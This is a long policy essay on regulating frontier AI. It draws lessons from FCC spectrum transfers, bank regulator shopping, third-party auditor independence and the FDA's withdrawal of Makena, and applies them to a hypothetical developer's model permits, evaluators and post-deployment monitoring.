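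Leasing could have offered a way around this rule. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Long-term de facto transfer leasing arrangements* treats a lease that hands over control as it would a sale, so the company owes a repayment. If the lease covers only part of the license, the company owes a proportionate share, which in this example would be $3.75 million for half of the frequencies. But under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Spectrum manager leasing arrangements*, the company may lease to a carrier of any size if the company keeps control of the license. Whether a company owes millions of dollars can therefore depend on who really controls the license, or the company that holds it.

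### Who controlled Northstar and SNR

In an auction that ended in January 2015, two little-known companies, Northstar Wireless and SNR Wireless, bid $13.3 billion for licenses and claimed small-business discounts worth $3.3 billion. The 25 percent discount was for bidders with average annual revenue of no more than $15 million. Dish, a satellite television company with annual revenue of about $14 billion, owned 85 percent of both companies.

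On paper, other investors controlled the two companies. The FCC looked at the agreements behind them and found that Dish had a large role in their management and business decisions. The other investors could also require Dish to buy them out after five years, just as the duty to repay the discount would end. In August 2015, the FCC concluded that Dish controlled both companies and refused the discounts.

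A federal appeals court agreed in 2017 that Dish had control, but ruled that the FCC should have given the companies a chance to change their agreements. The companies changed them, but in 2020 the FCC found that Dish still had too much control. The court upheld that finding in 2022, seven years after the FCC's first decision. Dish merged with EchoStar at the end of 2023, and the FCC's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) on a later sale to SpaceX lists Northstar and SNR as wholly owned EchoStar subsidiaries.

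AI companies could have a similar incentive, because several AI laws place their heaviest duties on developers with large revenues. A big company could try to avoid those duties by paying for a small developer's computing power and taking exclusive rights to its model. A regulator should ask to see such agreements before it grants a permit, because the model would be out of date after seven years of litigation.

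### LightSquared and GPS

A new owner may want to use a license very differently. In March 2010, the FCC allowed the hedge fund Harbinger Capital to take control of a satellite phone company that soon became LightSquared. Harbinger planned to add about 40,000 powerful transmitters on the ground. LightSquared's frequencies were next to those of GPS, whose signals are extremely faint by the time they arrive from space. There had been little interference while satellites were the main users, but a strong transmitter on the ground could overwhelm a GPS receiver.

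The FCC had allowed some ground transmitters in these frequencies since the early 2000s, to fill gaps in satellite coverage. In January 2011, it waived a rule so that LightSquared could serve phones that had no satellite connection, on condition that the company first solved any GPS interference. Bloomberg later reported that, according to a draft government summary of tests, 69 of 92 GPS receivers suffered harmful interference. In February 2012, the agency that manages the government's spectrum found no practical solution to the interference, and the FCC moved to withdraw the waiver. LightSquared filed for bankruptcy three months later.

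LightSquared blamed the receivers for picking up signals outside the GPS frequencies. It had a point, but people already relied on huge numbers of these receivers, including in aircraft, and the receivers would still have failed even if their manufacturers were at fault.

The company returned as Ligado and proposed to cut its transmitters' power by more than 99 percent. The FCC approved this in April 2020 over the Defense Department's objections. Two years later, a National Academies review found that most GPS receivers would work normally, but that some high-precision ones would not. Ligado never launched the network and filed for bankruptcy again in January 2025.

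The FCC erred in 2011 by giving permission, even conditional permission, before the tests. Investors put billions of dollars into a plan that the agency then had to stop. An AI regulator should ask a buyer how it intends to use a model, and test any new use that could harm outsiders before allowing it.

### EchoStar's sales to AT&T and SpaceX

In 2019, Dish promised to build a new national phone network, and the FCC made this a condition of many of Dish's licenses. SpaceX later complained that Dish "barely uses" some of the spectrum. According to Ars Technica's *FCC angers small carriers by helping AT&T and Starlink buy EchoStar spectrum* (2026), FCC chairman Brendan Carr threatened to revoke the licenses. EchoStar has said that Carr told it to sell the licenses or lose them.

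In August 2025, EchoStar agreed to sell one group of licenses to AT&T for $23 billion. SpaceX agreed in September and November to buy others for a total of $19.6 billion, according to Broadband Breakfast's *EchoStar, AT&T Close $23 Billion Spectrum Sale*. The companies applied for consent on September 18, and the FCC approved both sales on May 12, 2026, almost eight months later.

AT&T did not have to wait that long, because the FCC (2026) gave it special authority to use some of the frequencies right after the companies announced the deal. Converge Digest's *FCC Clears EchoStar Spectrum Sales to AT&T and SpaceX* (2026) reports that AT&T put them into service at nearly 23,000 sites under short-term leases. This was a sensible way to handle a slow review, because AT&T could have stopped using the frequencies if the FCC had refused the sale.

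SpaceX's purchase also involved a change of use. The licenses required a network on the ground, but SpaceX wanted to connect phones directly to satellites. The FCC waived the old requirement and set new ones. By November 30, 2036, for example, phones outdoors must be able to get a signal of a specified quality 90 percent of the time in 90 percent of each license area. This deadline comes sooner if SpaceX misses an earlier target. If FCC staff find that SpaceX has missed the final targets for a license, that license ends automatically and SpaceX can never get it back. These conditions are much easier to enforce than a promise to make good use of the spectrum.

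The Rural Wireless Association, which represents small carriers, argued that the FCC should instead take back the licenses and auction them, because EchoStar had allegedly failed to build what it promised. The FCC replied that its rules allow companies to sell these licenses even if they have not built the network, although it can check whether a sale is speculative. Selling probably put the spectrum to use faster than a court fight over revocation would have. But EchoStar also received more than $40 billion for licenses that the chairman had threatened to take away without compensation. An AI regulator should be able to block a sale by a permit holder under investigation, who could otherwise sell the model before losing the permit.

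The FCC also ruled that a private contract cannot change a license. A company that had bought some of EchoStar's licenses in Puerto Rico and the U.S. Virgin Islands argued that EchoStar had given up some of its satellite rights there in the sale, so SpaceX could not have them. The FCC answered that such an agreement could bind EchoStar, but SpaceX would still get all the rights that the FCC had granted.

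The hardest dispute was about unpaid bills. An EchoStar subsidiary, DISH Wireless, had hired companies to build the network, while other subsidiaries held the licenses. When DISH Wireless stopped honoring many of its contracts, it told at least one supplier that DISH Wireless did not own the licenses and was not entitled to the proceeds from selling them. The FCC made its consent to the sales conditional on a $2.4 billion fund for the suppliers' claims. EchoStar called this an "unprecedented involuntary escrow condition", according to Fierce Network's *FCC gives conditional OK to EchoStar's spectrum sales to AT&T, SpaceX*.

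DISH Wireless and several other EchoStar subsidiaries filed for bankruptcy on June 30. Their court filings raised the possibility of an $8.8 billion claim against the fund, based on a loan from another subsidiary, which would have left little or nothing for the suppliers. AT&T (2026) announced on July 28 that its purchase had closed. Two days later, another FCC *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2026) barred claims by EchoStar and its affiliates. SpaceX's purchase is due to close in late 2027, with a trust holding the licenses until then.

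The fund seems fair, since the suppliers had built what the licenses required. But it shows how much an agency can demand when it may refuse any sale it finds contrary to "the public interest". An AI law should list what the regulator may consider, such as the buyer's security, safeguards, safety staff and past violations. It should also make the whole corporate group responsible for meeting the permit's conditions. Otherwise, one subsidiary could hold the permit while another employed the safety staff and ran out of money.

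### How an AI model can change hands

The closest equivalent to selling a spectrum license is selling a model's weights. No other company may rely on Larkfield's permit, so a buyer would need its own, and the regulator should examine the buyer as a new applicant. Larkfield would also need consent to send the weights out of its data centers. The regulator should make keeping the cyber filter on a condition of the buyer's permit, because only Larkfield could enforce a clause in the sale contract.

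When someone buys the developer instead, the weights may not move at all. SpaceX bought the AI company xAI in February 2026. The FCC had to approve SpaceX's purchase of radio licenses, but no federal law required an AI regulator to approve its control of xAI's models. If a company bought Larkfield, an inspector would find the same digital fingerprint, filters and data centers as before, although new owners could now decide to weaken the safeguards or dismiss the safety staff. The permit should therefore require consent for a change of control. (The proposed FRONTIER Act provides for a filing when ownership changes.)

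A company can also gain much of a developer's value without buying the developer. In 2024, Microsoft hired most of the staff of the AI developer Inflection and paid for a license to its models, while Inflection remained a separate company. The UK's competition authority decided it could review the deal as a merger, then cleared it. An AI regulator could adapt the *Intermountain Microwave* questions to such cases by asking who can change the filters, who sees the usage logs, who employs the safety staff, who pays for the computing and who receives the revenue.

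Hosting by a cloud company resembles a lease. If Larkfield rents servers but keeps control of the weights, filters and logs, it can remain responsible, and notifying the regulator may be enough once its permit allows outside hosting. But if the cloud company sells access to Tern 2 as its own service and keeps the logs to itself, it should need approval and take on the duty to monitor, because Larkfield could hardly answer for misuse it could not see. Amazon's documentation for its Bedrock service, for example, has said that model developers cannot see customers' prompts.

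An open release transfers the model to everyone at once, including people the regulator would have rejected as buyers. The rough equivalent in spectrum is Wi-Fi, which people can use without a license. Because the FCC cannot supervise every user, it limits the power of Wi-Fi equipment and requires approval before anyone sells it. An AI regulator would likewise have to make its whole decision before an open release, and assume that some users will remove the safeguards. The comparison understates the risk from AI, though, because an altered model can do harm anywhere, while changing a Wi-Fi router's power affects only a small area.

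A transfer rule cannot prevent theft, because a thief will not apply for consent. The regulator can instead require strong security, and a report within hours if someone may have copied the weights. FCC agents can find an illegal radio station by tracing its signal to a building, but someone running stolen weights on private computers sends out no such signal.

### A seller can keep a copy

When EchoStar sold its licenses to AT&T, it gave up the right to transmit on those frequencies. Its phone brand, Boost Mobile, now relies largely on AT&T's network. If Larkfield sells the weights of Tern 2, it can give the buyer a copy and keep running its own. A spectrum license that has changed hands twice still has one holder, but if Larkfield sells the weights to three companies and each sells them to three more, 13 companies have the model:

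1 + 3 + 9 = 13

The regulator therefore has to ask what the seller will keep as well as what the buyer will get. Larkfield could promise to delete its copies, and an inspector could check its known servers, but nobody could prove that no backup existed elsewhere. The regulator should assume the seller still has the model unless there is good evidence that it doesn't.

Because a model can be copied, the regulator also gets less help from buyers in detecting violations. AT&T paid $23 billion for frequencies that others may not use, so it has a strong reason to notice and report interference. An unauthorized copy of Tern 2 does not make the buyer's copy run worse, and the buyer may never learn that it exists.

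AT&T's short-term leases worked because the FCC could have ended them before the sale was final. But a company that has received a model's weights can keep a copy even if the regulator later refuses the sale. A prospective buyer should therefore get access only through Larkfield's servers during the review, so that Larkfield can cut off that access.

A permit that allows transfers should limit the number of copies, including backups, and require the holder to report where each copy is and who can use it. The holder should need the regulator's consent to make a copy for another company, even if it keeps its own copy and no ownership changes. The buyer's permit should forbid resale without the same consent. The holders' reports would not reveal stolen or hidden copies, but the regulator would know which data centers to inspect first if Larkfield or a buyer lost its permit.

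## Preventing applicants from choosing the most lenient regulator

A developer that expects a regulator to refuse its application or revoke its permit may look for a different regulator. American banks have been able to do this since the 1860s, when the federal government began to charter banks alongside the states. Economists have shown how much the choice of regulator can matter.

### How financial firms choose a regulator

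A charter is a license to operate as a bank. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), part of the Treasury Department, charters and supervises national banks. A state-chartered bank has two supervisors, its state's banking department and a federal agency. The federal agency is the Federal Reserve if the bank joins the Federal Reserve System, and usually the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) if it doesn't. A bank can do much the same business under any of these arrangements and can convert from one charter to another.

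The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) gets nearly all its money from fees that national banks pay, and large banks pay more than small ones. When a large bank converts to a state charter, the OCC loses the bank's fees. This gives officials a reason to be lenient so that banks stay, but it doesn't prove that officials are lenient.

Under the European Union's passporting system, a financial firm authorized in one member state can usually do business in all the others without a second license. This saves firms from applying 27 times, but customers in Germany may depend on an examination by officials in Cyprus. The country that grants the license gets the fees and the jobs, while most of the firm's customers may live elsewhere.

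### State and federal examiners at the same banks

Comparing the ratings that different supervisors give to different banks is a poor way to measure leniency. If state-chartered banks got better ratings, they might be safer, or they might have chosen state charters because state examiners are generous.

In *Inconsistent Regulators* (2014), Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi avoided this problem by studying state-chartered banks that state and federal supervisors take turns examining. The law sets the interval between examinations, usually 12 or 18 months. Both supervisors apply the same rules and rate the bank on the same CAMELS scale, from 1 (best) to 5 (worst). CAMELS covers capital, asset quality, management, earnings, liquidity and sensitivity to market risk.

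State and federal examiners take turns examining the same bank, and neither the bank nor the examiners choose whose turn it is. Across thousands of examinations, banks should get worse just before a federal examination about as often as just before a state one, so a consistent difference in ratings has to come from the examiners.

Federal supervisors downgraded banks almost twice as often as state supervisors, who partly offset the downgrades by upgrading banks more often.

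Banks reported worse assets and higher capital ratios under federal supervisors, which suggests that federal examiners made them admit to bad loans rather than simply being too strict. Where state supervisors were more lenient relative to federal ones, more banks failed and fewer repaid government aid, but this is a correlation and so is weaker evidence than the comparison of ratings.

The researchers found no sign that state examiners were lenient because they hoped for jobs at the banks. State supervisors seem to have given more weight to the local economy, and some had fewer resources. An AI regulator in a state with many AI jobs could become lenient in the same way, without any corruption.

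This study measures how lenient supervisors are, but it does not show what happens when banks switch between them. *The Effects of Bank Charter Switching on Supervisory Ratings* (Rezende, 2014) found that banks tended to get better ratings after changing charters. Banks that switched also failed more often than other banks with the same ratings, so their new supervisors had probably been too generous.

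### Countrywide and the Office of Thrift Supervision

In March 2007 Countrywide, the largest mortgage lender in the United States, exchanged its bank's national charter for a federal savings charter. The OCC had supervised the bank and the Federal Reserve had supervised its parent company. Both then came under the Office of Thrift Supervision (OTS), a smaller agency for savings institutions. The Financial Crisis Inquiry Commission, which Congress created to investigate the 2008 crisis, reported that an internal Countrywide briefing described the OTS as less intrusive than the Federal Reserve in supervising parent companies.

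The OTS also relied on fees for its funding. Senate investigators found that one savings bank, Washington Mutual, provided 12 to 15 percent of the agency's revenue. In an email, the agency's director called Washington Mutual's chief executive "my largest constituent".

Countrywide had made many of its worst loans before it switched to the OTS, and Bank of America agreed to buy it ten months later, so the OTS cannot have caused most of Countrywide's losses. The case is better evidence of how easily a large company could change supervisors while its business was becoming riskier. Washington Mutual, which the OTS had supervised for years, collapsed in September 2008 in the largest bank failure in American history.

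Congress abolished the OTS in the Dodd-Frank Act of 2010 and divided its work among the OCC, the Federal Reserve and the FDIC. The same act generally bars a bank from converting between state and federal charters while it is under a formal enforcement order, or a written agreement with its supervisor, over a significant problem. The bank may still convert if the new supervisor sends the old one a plan for dealing with the problem and the old one does not object within 30 days. The new supervisor must then make sure the bank follows the plan.

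That rule would have stopped Countrywide only if its supervisors had already issued such an order. A bank that sees an order coming has a strong reason to switch regulators before it is issued. Federal supervisors had partly addressed this in 2009, when they agreed not to consider conversion requests while serious enforcement action was pending. An AI law should go a little further and bar a developer from switching regulators once an inspector notifies it of a serious problem.

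### Malta and the European crypto license

Crypto companies can now use a European passport too. The EU's Markets in Crypto-Assets Regulation has applied to exchanges and similar firms since December 30, 2024, and Malta was one of the first countries to authorize large firms under it.

In July 2025 the European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, published a review of how Malta had authorized one unnamed firm. The reviewers thought Malta's regulator had enough staff and expertise. But the regulator had granted the authorization while some important issues were unresolved, and ESMA said it should have been more thorough. The FCC had made a similar mistake with LightSquared.

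The review worried other countries, although it does not show that the firm chose Malta for lenient treatment or that any customer lost money. In September 2025 the French, Italian and Austrian regulators called for ESMA to supervise major crypto firms directly, and the head of the French authority told Reuters that France might refuse to accept some licenses issued by other countries. Malta's regulator replied that central supervision would add a layer of bureaucracy.

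The European Commission sided with the critics in December 2025 and proposed giving ESMA supervision of all crypto-asset service providers. The European Parliament and the member states must agree to the change. The last transitional period for firms working under older national rules ended on July 1, 2026. Since then, a crypto firm has needed an authorization from a national authority under the new regulation to serve EU customers. The deadline makes it more tempting to shop for a regulator, because a firm whose regulator is slow can lose its entire European business.

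### The case for competition among regulators

A single regulator can be too strict as well as too lenient. People blame it when a product it approved causes a disaster, but they rarely notice when it keeps a useful product off the market. In the 1990s, Alan Greenspan, then chairman of the Federal Reserve, defended the American system of bank supervision by arguing that a bank's freedom to change supervisors limits how arbitrary or rigid any one of them can be.

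The history of interest-paying checking accounts offers some evidence for this view. Federal law once banned interest on checking accounts. In 1972 the highest court in Massachusetts let the state's savings banks offer an account that paid interest and worked much like a checking account. Other New England states followed, and Congress allowed these accounts nationwide from the end of 1980. A single national regulator might have taken much longer to find out that the accounts were safe.

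*Is Three a Crowd?* (Rosen, 2003) studied banks that changed their federal supervisor and concluded that competition among supervisors had mostly been beneficial. Banks that switched generally earned higher returns without a matching increase in risk. Supervisors may also specialize, so that a bank with a new strategy moves to the supervisor that best understands that strategy.

This conflicts with Rezende's finding that banks that switched regulators failed more often than their ratings implied. The two studies measure different things over different periods, and both could be right if many banks switch for good business reasons while some switch to escape scrutiny. The rules should therefore try to preserve switching for business reasons. Regulators can usefully compete on speed, cost and expertise if they have to enforce the same standard and somebody checks that they do.

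### What an AI developer could choose

American AI developers cannot yet avoid a state's rules by switching to another state's charter, because state AI laws generally apply to any company that offers its models in the state, wherever its offices are. That would change if Congress made one state's approval valid in all 50. Larkfield AI could then apply in the most lenient state and sell access to Tern 2 nationwide, much as a crypto firm with a Maltese license can operate across the EU.

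In the EU, providers of the largest models cannot seek out a lenient regulator, because the AI Act gives the European Commission exclusive power to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. But when the Act requires an outside organization to assess a specialized high-risk system, the provider can choose any organization that a member state has approved for that work.

An AI company can choose its country more easily than a bank can. Larkfield could train a model in one country, host it in another and serve customers in a third. A country that objects to a hosted model can order Larkfield to block its users, but it cannot do this once a lenient country has approved an open release. Passporting would therefore be far riskier for open weights than for hosted access.

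The choice of evaluator, the organization that tests a model or reviews a developer's safety work, currently matters most. According to the Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), AI safety claims still rely entirely on tests by the companies themselves or by vendors they select. The six companies that made the auditing pledge to the White House can also choose their own auditors.

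### Why choosing an evaluator matters even if all of them are honest

Suppose private evaluators, rather than the regulator, check whether Tern 2's cyber filter blocks at least 97 percent of dangerous requests. The filter actually blocks 96 percent, so it should fail. Each evaluator tries 200 requests of its own and passes the filter if it blocks at least 194. The filter has about a 31 percent chance of passing each evaluator's test by luck.

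If Larkfield can hire three evaluators and show the regulator only the best result, the chance of passing more than doubles:

1 − (1 − 0.31)^3 ≈ 0.67, or 67 percent

None of the three has been lenient. The simplest protection is to make Larkfield register each evaluation with the regulator before it starts and report every result. Larger tests would help too.

Evaluators who want repeat business may also become lenient. The best evidence comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire private auditors to measure their pollution. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with 473 factories there. In the ordinary system, auditors often reported pollution just below the legal limit when it was actually higher.

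For a randomly chosen group of factories, the researchers changed the system by assigning auditors at random, paying them a fixed fee from a central fund, and sending other people to repeat some of the measurements. In the second year they also paid auditors more for accuracy. These auditors were about 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit. The factories then reduced their pollution, presumably because they could no longer rely on a favorable report.

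The experiment changed several things at once, so it cannot show how much random assignment would achieve alone. Pollution is also easier to remeasure than the danger of an AI model. But the size of the effect is a strong reason to stop developers from choosing and paying their own evaluators.

### Anthropic's proposal

In a policy framework published in June, Anthropic (2026) warned that companies may engage in "evaluator shopping" by seeking out the evaluators who ask the least of them and give the most generous assessments. It proposed that government agencies rate evaluators on criteria set in advance, such as the rigor of their public reasoning. The agencies could then assign highly rated evaluators to developers at random, particularly when the stakes are high.

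The framework also suggests licensing evaluators, paying them from a common industry fund, and making them wait before taking certain jobs. Evaluators would publish a review of the developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with its main claims. These reviews would make it easy for whoever rates the evaluators to spot one that never disagrees. Eventually, a government agency might do the evaluations itself.

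Anthropic proposed limiting developers' choice of evaluator, even though it would be one of the companies evaluated. But its framework says only that agencies "could" rate and assign evaluators. Its main requirement is only that developers engage at least one qualified independent evaluator, and a law could follow that requirement and still leave the choice to the developer.

If an agency rated evaluators mainly on their published reasoning, a well-written report based on weak tests might score highly. An AI regulator could make the ratings harder to game by rerunning a sample of each evaluator's tests and comparing the results, as Gujarat did when it repeated some of the measurements.

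### Licensing evaluators under the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for licensing evaluators is the *Frontier Risk Oversight, National Transparency, Independent Evaluation, and Reporting Act*, or FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026. Under the bill, a new official, the Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security, would license "independent verification organizations". To get a license, an organization would have to show that it is independent of the AI industry and submit a plan of the tests and methods it would use.

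The largest developers would have to hire one of these organizations for continuing assessments. This requirement would apply to developers that, over the previous 36 months, had more than $5 billion in revenue and spent at least $10 billion on AI development. The organization would report at least every six months and send each report to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not hold back a bad report or have it softened after seeing the final version.

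An organization would lose its license if it stopped being independent, if its methods became obsolete, or if models it had verified did not keep catastrophic risks acceptably low. In the last case, it could keep its license if it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate fix that the developer failed to make. This exception gives evaluators a good reason to report the problems they find.

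The threat of revoking a license may be hard to carry out if only two or three organizations can do the work, because revoking one could leave some developers with nobody to assess them. The bill partly addresses this by requiring the Government Accountability Office to report to Congress each year on the number, capacity and independence of licensed evaluators. It would also protect licensed evaluators from lawsuits over catastrophic harm, except for death or serious injury caused by willful misconduct. That may encourage more organizations to apply, but it removes another reason for them to be careful.

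Under the July text, the developer chooses its evaluator. Licensing excludes the worst candidates, but a developer can still hire the most lenient of those that qualify, and the bill's section on verification does not forbid switching evaluators after a critical report. The Under Secretary could write rules against this, and could also order an extra assessment at any time, including to check an earlier one. The wording seems to allow a different licensed organization to carry out the extra assessment. This protection is useful if the office has the staff to notice which reports look too generous. *The FRONTIER Act barely creates its implementing office* criticizes the bill on this point.

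In *The accounting lesson Congress still hasn't applied to AI*, an opinion article for accountants, Germer (2026) calls the bill a meaningful step forward but argues that oversight will begin too late without truly independent verification and records made at the time. Accounting has only partly solved this problem. After the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress created a board to inspect the auditors of public companies, but those companies still choose and pay their auditors.

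Government assignment would fix the main weakness in the July bill. On November 19, 2026, Trahan published a summary of an updated version, with the full text to follow, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. The details to check in that text are who selects the evaluator, who pays it, and whether a developer can reject the one it is assigned.

Congress has considered a similar restriction for credit ratings but did not adopt it. Companies that issue bonds choose and pay the agencies that rate them, and those agencies gave top ratings to many mortgage securities that failed in the 2008 crisis. In 2010 the Senate voted to have a public board assign the agencies for certain securities. The final Dodd-Frank Act required a study instead and left the decision to the Securities and Exchange Commission, which never set up an assignment system.

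### Comparing the remedies

Each remedy stops a different kind of shopping.

| Remedy | What it prevents | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| One authority | Choosing among states or agencies | Nobody can correct it if it becomes too strict or too lenient |
| A federal minimum | Choosing a state with weaker rules | States can enforce the same rules differently |
| Recognition with a right to object | One country's mistake spreading to all the others | Objections come too late once a developer has released the weights |
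| No switching during enforcement | Escaping a known problem | A company can leave before the case begins |
| Assigned evaluators | Hiring the most lenient evaluator | There may be too few qualified evaluators |

The bank study shows the limits of a federal minimum. State and federal examiners used the same rules and rating scale, but federal examiners downgraded banks almost twice as often. Federal officials would also need to repeat some of the states' assessments and take over from any state whose results were consistently too generous.

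A single authority also does not require Congress to block stronger state laws. The FRONTIER Act would stop states from passing new laws on several subjects, including outside audits of frontier developers. *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes*, from the advocacy group ARI, calls that approach controversial. If states could add requirements but not waive federal ones, developers would face more paperwork but would have no lenient state to move to.

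A single federal authority seems the best choice for a frontier model such as Tern 2, because only a few companies build such models and any harm could spread far beyond one state. Other countries could accept the authority's approval of hosted access but keep the right to object, perhaps within 30 days, and to block the model at home. For an open release, they should be able to object before the developer publishes the weights, although no country could force another to act on its objection.

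The authority should then assign the evaluators. Suppose there are eight developers and five licensed evaluators, one of them lenient. If the developers can choose, all eight may hire the lenient one. With random assignment, it would evaluate 1.6 developers on average, and the authority could compare its results with those of the other four. Developers would pay into a common fund, which would pay evaluators the same fee whatever they found.

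A purely random draw could assign a biology specialist to test Tern 2's hacking abilities. The regulator should therefore draw separately for each kind of risk and exclude anyone with a recent financial connection to the developer. Larkfield could object to an evaluator for a stated reason, such as a conflict of interest, but not because of an earlier unfavorable report. If Larkfield gets a new evaluator, the old reports and unfinished repairs should stay attached to the permit, and the new evaluator should have to explain any large difference from the earlier findings.

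For some risks, this process might leave only one or two evaluators, and drawing lots between them would provide little protection. The government would then have to do the testing itself, or pay to train more evaluators before requiring their approval for release.

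## Detecting drift and withdrawing an approval

An evaluator sees Tern 2 only while testing it. Larkfield could relax a filter the following week, or a customer could start using the model for something nobody has examined. The regulator needs ways to learn of such changes between evaluations, and powers to act on them.

### How a regulator learns of drift

The developer's own reports are the cheapest source of information. Larkfield knows when it retrains a filter, adds a tool or copies the weights to another data center, so it can report every change it makes on purpose. It cannot report a scaffold that a customer built privately, and it can leave out anything it wants to hide. The reports describe the system rather than people's conversations, so they don't intrude on users' privacy. But they contain trade secrets and describe weak points in the safeguards, so the regulator has to guard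 them as carefully as Larkfield does.

Usage records can reveal new uses, misuse and customers who share their access, but collecting them intrudes the most on privacy. When Anthropic launched Fable 5, it began keeping customers' data for 30 days to study and stop attempts to get around the safeguards. The company conceded in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) that this policy had "real costs for us with customers".

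One conversation is often not enough to identify misuse. According to OpenAI's *Previewing GPT-5.6 Sol* (2026), a suspicious request can therefore lead the company to review other conversations from the same account.

Some invented figures for Tern 2 show how many innocent people such monitoring can affect. Of its 200 million conversations a month, say 2,000 are real hacking attempts. An automated monitor flags 90 percent of those and, by mistake, 0.1 percent of the rest:

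real attempts flagged = 0.9 × 2,000 = 1,800

harmless conversations flagged ≈ 0.001 × 200,000,000 = 200,000

Fewer than 1 in 100 flagged conversations would be a real attempt. A second, more careful automated check could remove most of the false alarms before a person reads the conversations. OpenAI uses a larger model for this in higher-risk cases. The regulator usually needs only monthly totals and the details of confirmed cases.

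Repeat testing can detect a stronger model or a weaker filter, whatever the cause, without any customer data, but it cannot detect a new holder or a new use. The regulator has to keep the test questions secret. A developer that recognizes the regulator's account could also apply a stricter filter to it than to others. Volkswagen did something similar with its diesel cars, whose software recognized official emissions tests and reduced pollution during them. Researchers at West Virginia University measured the exhaust on ordinary roads and found far more pollution, and Volkswagen admitted the deception in 2015.

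An AI regulator can likewise run its tests through ordinary accounts. If Larkfield gave a weaker filter to 1 percent of accounts, the chance that 300 randomly chosen accounts would include at least one of them is:

1 − 0.99^300 ≈ 0.95, or 95 percent

Inspectors can find things that no outside test would reveal, such as an unreported copy of the weights or an internal version that runs without filters. They can also compare Larkfield's reports with its server logs, which gives the company a reason to report honestly. The NRC stations inspectors permanently at nuclear plants, and an inspector based at Larkfield could hear about a change within days. But each additional person with access to the weights or customer records could leak them, so inspectors should work on the company's premises and take away only their findings.

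Employees may know about a change that the company has hidden from everyone else. In September 2015 Erika Cheung, a former employee of the blood-testing company Theranos, wrote to the federal agency that certifies laboratories. Its inspectors found serious problems, and in July 2016 the agency revoked the certificate of the company's California laboratory. Cheung took a personal risk, and a regulator cannot count on anyone to do the same. A law can make such reports more likely by protecting whistleblowers from dismissal and overriding contracts that forbid them to share company secrets with the regulator. The regulator then has to protect those secrets and the employee's name.

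Developers, customers or outside researchers file incident reports after something goes wrong. These reports can reveal faults nobody thought to test for, though sometimes only after people have been hurt. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) announced a program through which security researchers can report ways around the model's safeguards, which may bring some faults to light sooner. Publishing a report immediately could help others repeat the attack, so the regulator should get the full report at once and publish it after the developer fixes the fault.

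### Why released weights largely escape monitoring and recall

Most of these methods work only while the developer runs the model. If Larkfield published Tern 2's weights, the regulator could still test the published version, collect incident reports and watch popular download sites for copies. But the regulator would not receive usage records for private copies, and the digital fingerprint would not identify altered copies.

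Recall also depends on whether the developer runs the model. Anthropic could shut off Fable 5 on the day the government restricted it because people used it through servers that Anthropic or its cloud partners controlled. If Anthropic had published the weights at launch, users would have had three days to download them before the restriction.

The government could still have told American cloud companies to stop offering the model and asked websites to remove the file. That would have some effect, because running a frontier model takes expensive hardware. But it would least affect foreign governments and well-funded criminals, who can afford their own.

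### Makena: four years to withdraw a drug after a failed trial

A regulator that can remove a product may still take years to do so. In February 2011 the FDA approved Makena, a drug meant to reduce the risk of premature birth in women who had already had one. In a trial of 463 women, 37 percent of those who took Makena gave birth before 37 weeks, compared with 55 percent of those on a placebo. The trial did not show that the drug made babies healthier. The FDA therefore used accelerated approval, which lets it accept an indirect sign of benefit on condition that the company runs another trial to confirm the benefit.

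The second trial included 1,708 women in nine countries and ended in 2018. According to the FDA's *Presentation by the Center for Drug Evaluation and Research*, 11 percent of women on Makena gave birth before 35 weeks, compared with 12 percent on the placebo, a difference that could easily be due to chance. Death or serious complications affected 5.4 percent of newborns in the Makena group and 5.2 percent in the placebo group.

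The manufacturer announced these results on March 8, 2019, and that October the FDA's outside advisers voted 16 to 0 that the trial had failed to confirm the benefit. In October 2020, the FDA's drug center proposed withdrawing the approval, and the manufacturer asked for a hearing nine days later. The FDA granted the hearing ten months after the request and held it fourteen months after that.

*Presiding Officer's Written Report Summarizing Public Hearing* (Witten, 2023) describes extensive preparations during that time, including disputes over document requests. Another company, Covis, had meanwhile acquired the drug. At the hearing in October 2022, the advisers voted 14 to 1 against leaving Makena on the market. The case followed the FDA's expedited procedures, which Congress changed in December 2022, but not for cases already under way.

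In March 2023 Covis agreed to withdraw Makena voluntarily but asked for time for patients to finish treatment. The FDA's leaders refused to delay their decision, according to BioPharma Dive, and withdrew the approval on April 6, four years after the trial results became public. Fortune (2023) reported that the agency had never before forced the withdrawal of a drug approved on promising early data. In earlier cases, manufacturers had withdrawn their drugs voluntarily once the FDA made its intentions clear.

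The approval had also made it harder to collect the missing evidence. The second trial took nearly a decade, partly because American women could get Makena from a doctor but might get a placebo in the trial. The FDA estimated that another trial would take at least as long. A trial of whether months of conversations with Tern 2 help people with depression would face the same difficulty if anyone could already use the model.

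### Who had to prove what

The FDA could withdraw Makena's approval because the required trial had failed to confirm the drug's benefit, without having to prove that the drug was useless. Several advisers thought that nobody yet knew whether it worked, and one abstained because the studies had not shown it to be ineffective either. If the FDA had been required to prove that Makena did not work, this uncertainty could have kept it on sale.

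The FDA's formal hearings on drug safety and effectiveness follow the same principle, although Makena's hearing used a different procedure. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Purpose; oral and written testimony; burden of proof* requires a company that contests a withdrawal to prove that its product is safe, effective or both, depending on what the company claims.

Some other agencies bear the burden of proof themselves. The Drug Enforcement Administration, for example, registers companies that handle certain chemicals used to make illegal drugs. Under the Code of Federal Regulations' *Burden of proof*, it must prove its case at a hearing to revoke a registration.

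Even when the company bears the burden of proof, a regulator must do more than raise a doubt. The FDA tried to ban implants of DES, a hormone that farmers used to make livestock grow faster, after residues turned up in meat. In 1974 a federal appeals court ruled that the agency had not sufficiently investigated whether the residues were dangerous (Environmental Law Reporter, 1974). The manufacturer could keep selling the implants in the meantime.

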